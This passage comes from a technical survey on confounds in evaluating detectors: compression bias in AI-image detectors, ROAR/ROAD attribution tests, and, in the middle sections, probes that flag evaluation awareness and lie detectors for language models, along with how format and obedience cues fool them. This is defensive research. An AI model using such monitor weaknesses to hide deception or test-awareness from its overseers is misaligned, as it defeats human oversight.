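Grommelt and colleagues also list differences that their matching did not remove. Stable Diffusion learned from LAION, a collection of pictures from the web, while the detectors' photographs came from ImageNet, so a detector might learn to tell the two collections apart by style. Some generators also add hidden marks to their output, which help a detector identify images from those generators but not from others. They recommend training detectors on the same photographs that the generator learned from, with near-equal compression and size.

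The choice of photographs can decide whether a detector appears to work. In *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images*, Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2024) tested ten existing detectors on pictures by the generator DALL·E 3. With photographs from the COCO collection, six of them had an AUROC above 0.95. With photographs from the RAISE collection, only one of those six stayed above 0.61, and one fell from 0.995 to 0.002, so it ranked the pictures almost exactly backwards. The generated pictures also differed between the two tests, because Cozzolino and colleagues had matched them to the subjects in each collection.

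They suspect JPEG bias. The same detector's score fell from 0.893 to 0.311 on another of their RAISE test sets, which contains only uncompressed images, including pictures generated by SDXL. A detector that treats missing compression traces as a sign of generation would make these mistakes. The tested detector had been trained with random compression, which fits the argument that this does not equalise the classes.

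### Unequal compression in studies from 2026

Format can distort a result even if the detector had no chance to learn from it. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) examines detectors that are not trained on labelled pictures. One passes a picture through the part of Stable Diffusion that encodes and reconstructs images, then measures how much the picture changes, which tends to be less for generated pictures.

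On 800 photographs and 700 generated pictures from GenImage, one version of this detector had an AUROC of 0.740 on the original files and 0.762 after Zhou and Wang compressed everything at quality 50. They attribute the increase to the photographs already being JPEGs, which further compression altered less than it altered the generated PNGs. When they re-encoded every picture at quality 95 before repeating the test, the increase shrank from 0.022 to 0.011.

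The format mismatch therefore accounts for only about half of the apparent gain. Almost all of the rest came from BigGAN, for which AUROC rose from 0.879 to 0.979. BigGAN's pictures are tiny, and this version of the detector enlarges them before scoring. When Zhou and Wang scored pictures at their original size, compression lowered AUROC from 0.735 to 0.693, so the gain also depended on resizing. The test used 1,500 pictures and had no confidence intervals, so part of a 0.01 change may also be due to chance.

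Re-encoding at quality 95 also gives both classes the same final compression but not the same history, because the photographs have now gone through JPEG twice and the generated pictures once. Grommelt and colleagues raised this objection to random compression. The check is still useful. When Zhou and Wang applied no further compression, re-encoding changed the AUROC of the four scores they compared by at most 0.010, so the original compression mismatch mainly distorted the claim about robustness. The trained detectors in the GenImage experiments, by contrast, dropped almost to chance once the mismatch was removed.

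Saving both classes as JPEGs is not enough either, because their compression can still differ. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) evaluated several detectors on 1,000 photographs of faces and 1,000 faces generated by StyleGAN, which had learned from the same collection of photographs. Every file was a 1024×1024 JPEG. The two classes therefore matched in size and source, as Grommelt and colleagues recommend, but not in compression.

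A JPEG encoder splits an image into 8×8-pixel blocks, represents each block as a mixture of patterns, divides the strength of each pattern by a number from a quantisation table, and rounds the result. Larger numbers discard more detail. The file's header stores the table. Singh and colleagues inspected 250 files from each class. All the photographs shared one table, whose numbers add up to 1,483, and all the generated faces shared another, whose numbers add up to 375. A rule that checked only this sum would classify all 500 files correctly.

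The detectors read pixels, not headers, but the rounding leaves traces in the pixels. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.996 on the faces but 0.456 on a second test set of 80 screenshots. The 95% confidence interval for the screenshots was 0.33 to 0.59, so the detector may have done no better than chance on them. Screenshots are rescaled copies, and making them erases the difference in compression. The detector may have lost a compression cue, or it may not work on other kinds of pictures. Singh and colleagues write that re-encoding both classes of faces identically and scoring them again would separate these explanations, but they have not done it. They discovered the difference in compression only because a reviewer asked about it.

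### Prompts matched for length and then for layout

Texts pose the same difficulty, because every text has some length and layout. Researchers who study whether language models can tell a test from ordinary use often train a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. The probe learns to separate test questions from real users' requests. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) asked whether such probes detect testing or just the format of test questions.

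The median user request was 113 characters long, and the median question was 248. Devbunova divided the questions into 30 bands by length and drew the same number of requests from each band, which gave 1,076 prompts per class with nearly the same distribution of lengths. The layout still differed, because the test questions had fixed formats such as multiple choice and the requests did not. The probe labelled 98.8% of the test questions as tests. It also labelled 94.5% of user requests as tests after a language model had rewritten them in a test format, but none of the conversational lines from a dialogue test.

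Devbunova then retrained the probe on all four groups, so that both layouts appeared in both classes. On held-out prompts, it labelled all of the dialogue lines as tests but only 7.2% of the rewritten requests.

The retrained probe no longer depends on layout alone. Devbunova concludes that it learned the underlying concept, but the experiment does not establish this. Every user request, rewritten or not, came from one collection of chatbot conversations, and the held-back prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts, so a probe that recognised the topics of that collection would score just as well. The dialogue lines were also shorter than the other prompts and the rewritten requests slightly longer, so adding them made the two classes less closely matched in length. Testing the probe on prompts from new sources would address the topic problem.

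### Lie detectors trained on matched answers

Probes can also serve as lie detectors by predicting from a language model's activations whether its answer is true or false. One existing training dataset pairs true and false answers that closely match. In a typical pair, one answer places Krasnodar in Russia and the other places it in South Africa, with otherwise the same wording and nearly the same length.

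One difference between the classes remained. The prompt asked the model to state a fact, so a true statement followed the instruction and a false one did not, and the probe could learn to detect instruction-following instead of truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions such as "What is 7+6?" and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The correct answer broke the instruction by using parentheses, (13), while the wrong answer used square brackets, [11]. The probe's AUROC was 0.105, so it usually rated the wrong answer as more truthful.

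The researchers retrained the probe with counterexamples, in which an instruction told the model to answer a yes-or-no question incorrectly. The data included both the true answer, which disobeyed the instruction, and the false answer, which obeyed it. These questions made up a third of the new training data, so obedience still matched truth in most examples, but a probe that relied on obedience would be wrong on the counterexamples. The table compares the original and retrained probes on Llama 3.3 70B. Both training sets included the same two topics of facts.

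| Test | AUROC without counterexamples | AUROC with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Truth against obedience | 0.105 | 1.000 |
| Truth against the beliefs of a character | 0.791 | 1.000 |
| Truth against the likelier answer | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Role-play, each answer after its own prompt | 0.899 | 0.981 |
| Role-play, both answers after the same prompt | 0.885 | 0.975 |

The researchers note that the perfect score on obedience is unsurprising, because they designed the training data to produce it. The role-play tests are better evidence. They use answers that three language models gave while playing 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and the training data contained no such characters. But the gain may not come entirely from breaking the link with obedience, because the counterexamples also introduced yes-or-no questions and a new kind of instruction. A third probe,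 trained with ordinary yes-or-no questions, would show whether the added variety alone helps.

The two role-play tests show the effect of equalising a feature in the test data only. In the first, true answers always followed a prompt for a helpful assistant and false ones a prompt for the character, so the prompt alone revealed the label. In the second, both answers followed the character's prompt. One earlier probe's score fell from 0.862 on the first test to 0.438 on the second. Its developers had trained it on identical statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest, so the instruction was the only difference it could learn.

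But giving both classes the same prompt introduced another difference between them. After a flat-earther's prompt, the true answer disobeys the instruction and is also less likely than the false one. When von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the assistant's prompt instead, the same probe scored 0.819. Pairing an answer with a prompt that did not produce it therefore does not fully explain the probe's failure.

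A probe that reads the reply of the language model Gemma 4 31B to "Did you lie?" passed the tests for obedience, likelihood and characters' beliefs with AUROCs of at least 0.99, but its AUROC was 0.171 when both role-play answers followed the character's prompt. The researchers take this as a sign that further confounds remain.

Matching also requires correct labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently call honest or deceptive. von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. By that definition, a model that plays a flat-earther at a user's request is lying, even if the user knows it is playing a part.

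## Using removal and retraining to test feature-importance scores

The experiments so far each start with a feature that somebody already suspected, such as comments or file size. Attribution methods can suggest other features to test. They score how much each part of an input contributed to a trained model's output, and averaging the scores over many inputs gives a ranking of features. To test the ranking, researchers can remove the top-ranked features, retrain the model, and check whether performance falls further than it does after removing features at random.

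### What attribution methods compute

The simplest method uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one part of the input changes slightly. Suppose a detector's score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the number of comments goes from zero to five, and then stays at 1. For a file with ten comments, adding or removing one comment doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero even though the comments produced the whole score. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by averaging the gradient over small steps from a neutral reference, here a file without comments, to the real input. The average is 0.1 per comment, and multiplying it by ten comments gives 1, the full rise in score.

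SHAP applies Shapley values to a single prediction. If a detector's average output is 0.5 and its output for one file is 0.9, SHAP might give +0.3 to the comments, +0.15 to the variable names and −0.05 to the file's length, which add up to the difference of 0.4. The calculation requires the detector's output when some features are unknown. One version of SHAP fills them in with values from other files, regardless of the rest of the file, and its explanations are called "true to the model". Another uses only values that are plausible given the rest of the file, and its explanations are called "true to the data". To rank features, researchers usually average the absolute values across files, so the ranking doesn't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

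Different methods can rank features differently, and there is no known correct ranking to compare them with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who knew what was important to a model would not need to estimate it.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". For a picture classifier it works as follows:

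1. Train the classifier and score every pixel of every training and test picture with the attribution method.
2. In each picture, replace the top t% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training pictures and measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.
4. Repeat for several values of t and plot accuracy against t.
5. Do the same with randomly chosen pixels.

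If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall faster than it does with random removal.

Retraining makes a large difference. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a ResNet-50 network was 76.68% accurate. After the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels, the original network's accuracy was 0.5%, but a retrained network reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's drop therefore came from the altered pictures being unfamiliar, not from lost information.

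Hooker and colleagues also used Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species), and trained five networks for each setting. As a second control, they ranked pixels with an edge detector, which finds sharp changes in brightness without using the network. The table gives accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels.

| How pixels were chosen for removal | Birdsnap | Food-101 | ImageNet |
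|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 66.65% | 84.54% | 76.68% |
| Random | 38.12% | 68.37% | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 44.33% | 69.58% | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 56.08% | 78.36% | 66.75% |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.76% | 75.69% | 70.38% |
| Integrated gradients | 60.30% | 80.87% | 68.20% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients | 12.40% | 8.34% | 11.09% |
| VarGrad on gradients | 9.23% | 15.69% | 10.41% |

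Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals inside the network) all did worse than random removal. The paper says this held for every share of pixels removed, but in its own results guided backpropagation beat random removal by 0.4 to 1.6 points when 10% of the pixels were removed.

Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad clearly beat random removal. Both compute the gradient for 15 noisy copies of each picture. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance. Plain SmoothGrad, which averages without squaring, did badly. On Birdsnap, removing its top-ranked 90% of pixels left an accuracy of 65.02%, almost the same as with no removal. This is partly because a pixel with a large negative score matters to the output but ranks at the bottom unless the researcher squares the scores. Squaring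 does not explain the whole gain, since it made the three basic methods only slightly better than random.

The researchers also tried the reverse test, keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest, but it separated the methods poorly. Together, the two tests required 540 altered datasets and 2,700 trained networks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, calls retraining tests among the more defensible in the literature, but notes that the computation they require has kept them small.

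### Redundant inputs

As in any retraining ablation, redundancy can hide the importance of the removed inputs. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the ranking is poor or the remaining inputs carry the same information. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and recommend removing several different fractions of the input to look for a sudden drop in accuracy when the last copy of the information is removed.

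*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a film review: "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a classifier relies only on "great", a correct importance ranking puts that word first. But after "great" is masked, a retrained classifier can use "liked" and do just as well, so the correct ranking fails the test.

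Their solution, Recursive ROAR, computes a new ranking from the retrained model after each masking step. The retrained model relies on "liked", so a good attribution method now ranks that word first and the next step masks it. They tested four attribution methods on eight text datasets with two kinds of network, masking another 10% of the words at each step. Their summary score is 0% if a method does no better than random masking and 100% if the first step removes everything useful.

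No method was best in every case. On the language inference dataset SNLI, integrated gradients scored 56.7% with RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model, but −13.9% with a smaller network trained from scratch. For diabetes detection from long health records, which repeat a lot of information, gradients passed the recursive test but not the original one.

Recursive ROAR tests an attribution method rather than a particular ranking, because only the first ranking describes the original detector. Each later ranking describes a retrained model. Madsen and colleagues accept that the result applies to a type of model rather than to one trained copy. Removing 10% at each step can also be too coarse to catch every duplicate.

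### When the pattern of removed parts reveals the label

ROAR removes different parts from each input, and the choice of parts can depend on the label. Suppose the word "ensure" appears in 60 of 100 AI-written files and 40 of 100 human ones. A detector that uses only this word is right 60% of the time. Because the word is evidence of AI authorship, an attribution method that scores how much each word supports a file's correct label ranks "ensure" high in AI files and low in human files. The researcher then replaces the top-ranked word in each file with a placeholder.

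Now 60 AI files contain a placeholder in place of "ensure", and only human files still contain the word. A retrained detector can correctly label the 60 files as AI and the 40 as human. Of the other 100 files, 60 are human, so it labels all 100 as human and is right on 160 of the 200 files, or 80%. Accuracy rose because the word was removed only from the AI files, which added information about the label. Removing the word from every file would have lowered accuracy to 50%.

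Madsen and colleagues describe the same effect with the word "and" in film reviews. They argue that this effect can make an attribution method look worse than it is, but not better. This weakens their claim that a method that fails Recursive ROAR is unfaithful, since leakage could also cause the failure.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much the pattern reveals in pictures. Let x′ be the altered picture, y the label, and M the mask, a map of which pixels were removed. The information that x′ carries about the label splits into three parts:

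I(x′; y) = I(x′; y | M) + I(M; y) − I(M; y | x′).

The first term is the information the remaining pixels provide to someone who already has the mask, which is what the test is meant to measure. The second is the information the mask provides by itself. The third is the information the mask would add for someone who already has the altered picture. If the filler is one fixed colour, anyone can read the mask off the picture, so the third term is zero and the mask's information counts in full.

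One network was trained only on the masks, without any pixel values, for images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures.

To hide which pixels had been removed, they replaced each one with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. They then ranked eight attribution methods twice, once removing the most important pixels first and once removing the least important first. With a fixed filler, the two rankings were unrelated (rank correlation −0.01, where 1 means the same order). With the new filler, the correlation was 0.61.

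The new filler also made altered pictures look less unusual. Tests with and without retraining then ranked the attribution methods similarly, with correlations for the two removal orders rising from 0.15 and 0.09 to 0.84 and 0.94. Rong and colleagues therefore skip retraining, which cuts the time needed to test one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. They call this version ROAD, for "remove and debias". *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses it to test a new attribution method on three ImageNet classifiers.

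ROAD may transfer poorly to detectors. Averaging neighbouring pixels destroys the fine texture that some detectors use to identify generated images, and the average of two neighbouring words in a program has no meaning. For detectors with named features, it is simpler to remove the same feature from every file, so that what is removed cannot differ between classes. The edit must not leave a placeholder, because the detector could still use it to identify which files had the feature.

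### Blurred scores that pass the test more easily

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2026), Song, Cha and Seo make a different objection, which they first posted in 2023. By the data-processing inequality, blurring an attribution map (the picture formed by the pixel scores) without using the model or the data cannot add information about the model. Yet the blurred map can get a better ROAR score than the original.

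The proof uses two random bits, X₁ and X₂, and a label equal to X₁. An attribution method ranks X₁ first for half of all models and X₂ first for the other half, so its ranking gives information about the model. The test removes the top-ranked bit and retrains the model. Accuracy is then 50% if the removed bit was X₁ and 100% if it was X₂, an average of 75%. If every ranking instead puts X₁ first, accuracy is always 50%, the best possible ROAR score, even though the ranking no longer depends on the model.

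To see whether this happens in practice, they smoothed maps from nine sources, including the random and edge-detector controls, and compared scores on three image datasets at three removal levels. Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a filter that spreads each local maximum improved it in 74. The same edits improved the ROAD score in 78 and 76 comparisons, respectively, so ROAD did not solve the problem.

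The shape of the removed area seems to explain this. On CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs, the researchers removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area. With half of each image removed, retrained accuracy was 70.99% for scattered pixels and 28.15% for the rectangle. A network can estimate a missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't fill in a bird that the rectangle covers. A map with smooth patches therefore scores better on this test than a speckled one, whether or not it describes the model accurately.

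This casts doubt on the earlier comparison. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. Scattered random pixels were therefore an easy control for the first two methods to beat, and random blocks would have been a fairer one.

Song and colleagues claim only that a better ROAR score is not, by itself, evidence of a more informative map, and they recommend reporting each map's smoothness alongside its score. Their objection does not show that blurring makes a ranking worse. Blurring may remove noise from the scores, and a less noisy map can identify useful regions better without containing more information, just as simplifying the training data can help a detector.

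### Removing named features from a table

The problem of mask shape doesn't arise with tables of named features, and small models take little compute to retrain. In *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a student would answer the next question correctly, a two-class task like those of detectors. They used 2009 and 2012 data from one tutoring platform, with 13 features, including the problem's difficulty, the student's past accuracy and the response time. Their model was XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting for which SHAP values can be computed exactly.

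They split the data by student, ranked the features on validation data, and measured AUROC on separate test data after removing the top features and retraining. They then repeated the removal, retraining and measurement with ten random sets of features of the same size.

| Features removed | 2012, by SHAP | 2012, random | 2009, by SHAP | 2009, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.786 | 0.786 |
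| 1 | 0.733 | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.780 |
| 3 | 0.715 | 0.757 | 0.739 | 0.772 |
| 5 | 0.647 | 0.750 | 0.693 | 0.762 |
| 9 | 0.568 | 0.688 | 0.594 | 0.710 |

Removing features by SHAP ranking lowered performance more than random removal every time, and two simpler rankings also did so in most cases. Permutation importance measures how much a fixed model's performance falls when one feature is shuffled, and split gain measures how much a feature helps the trees separate the classes. Removing seven features from the 2012 data by permutation importance lowered AUROC to 0.586, compared with 0.632 for SHAP. Split gain did worse than random removal once, on the 2009 data, where removing its top feature left an AUROC of 0.784, slightly higher than after a random removal. The results support using a sensible ranking, but they don't favor SHAP over the simpler ones.

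The experiment also exposed errors in the data and the code. In an earlier version of the 2009 data, AUROC rose from 0.805 to 0.817 when the researchers removed a second feature. The file listed some answers several times, once for each skill the problem tested, so a feature that summarised a student's recent answers could contain the answer to be predicted. On the repeated rows, that feature alone had an AUROC of 0.965. After they removed the duplicates, the rise disappeared and the ranking changed.

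*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) applies ROAR to five attribution methods on two public tabular datasets, one for predicting income and one for predicting credit-card default. On each dataset, the areas under the accuracy curve for the five methods differed by less than 0.01. Katakam concludes that all five identify comparably important features. However, the paper reports no comparison with removing features at random, so the methods might be equally good or equally uninformative. The credit model also had an accuracy of only 77.4% before any removal. About 78% of the customers in that dataset did not default, so always predicting "no default" would do as well, and accuracy had little room to fall.

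Katakam also used artificial data, where the formula that produced the label was known. In the hardest task, six of 20 features determined the label, and SHAP assigned 49.6% of its total score to the other 14. These scores may still be correct, because the network may have used features that don't affect the label. It fitted its training data perfectly but was right on only 84% of the test data.

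### Why a ranking and an ablation can disagree

In the study by Padi and colleagues, response time had the third-highest SHAP importance on the 2009 data, with 13% of the total. Retraining without it lowered AUROC from 0.786 to 0.775, a loss of less than 4% of the model's gain over guessing. Both results can be correct, because SHAP describes the original model and the ablation tests a new one trained without response time.

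The example with two identical cues shows the largest possible disagreement. Suppose a detector uses only the first cue, outputs 0.9 when it is present and 0.1 when it is absent, and half the files have it. The version of SHAP that is true to the model gives the first cue an absolute score of 0.4 for every file and the second a score of zero. The version that is true to the data gives each cue an absolute score of 0.2. The first cue's leave-one-out importance is still zero, and all three results are correct.

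Redundancy is one possible cause. The obvious substitute for response time was the student's average response time on earlier questions, but removing both features lowered AUROC by 0.013, only slightly more than the 0.011 from removing one. Another possible cause is that SHAP counts every change in the output, while AUROC changes only when the order of the examples changes.

The choice of metric can also produce the opposite disagreement, where removing a feature with low SHAP importance causes a large drop in measured performance. In the earlier example, TPR at 1% FPR fell to zero because two human files moved to the top of the ranking. If the removed feature was a copyright notice found only in those two files, its SHAP importance would be tiny.

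Even a harmful feature can score high, as the dynamic features did in the Windows malware detector. Averaging absolute values also hides the direction of a feature's effect, as with the comments in AI-written code.

Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, found a disagreement of this kind across a whole ranking. They tested SHAP and integrated gradients on regression models for house prices and particle-physics data. In a fixed model, they replaced one example's features with another's in ranked order and measured how quickly the prediction moved. On the physics data, SHAP's ranking scored 18.5 and a random order scored −0.4.

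When Hama and colleagues removed features and retrained the model, the error rose in an almost straight line, so removing the top-ranked features raised it about as much as removing the others. They write that either the methods could not identify the important features or other features could replace them. The methods' success on the fixed model makes the second explanation more plausible, although that test measures individual predictions and the retraining test measures overall accuracy.

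### A protocol for testing a ranking

The following steps suit a detector with named features.

1. Choose the performance score, the test data and the groups of related features before looking at any ranking.
2. Compute one ranking for all files, on data that is not part of the test set. Repeat it with several training seeds to see whether the order is stable.
3. Remove the top feature, then the top two, three, five and so on, from both classes in the training and test data. Retrain each time with several seeds.
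4. Compare the falls with those from random removals of the same number of features, and with a simple alternative such as permutation importance. With only a dozen or so features, retraining without each one in turn takes about as long as ten random draws and is more informative.
5. If performance hardly falls, compute a new ranking from the retrained detector and continue, or remove related features as a group.
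6. Treat any rise in performance as a possible error. Check for duplicated files, for features that contain the label, and for an edit that affects the classes differently.
7. To make a claim about the original detector, also change the feature in its test inputs without retraining.
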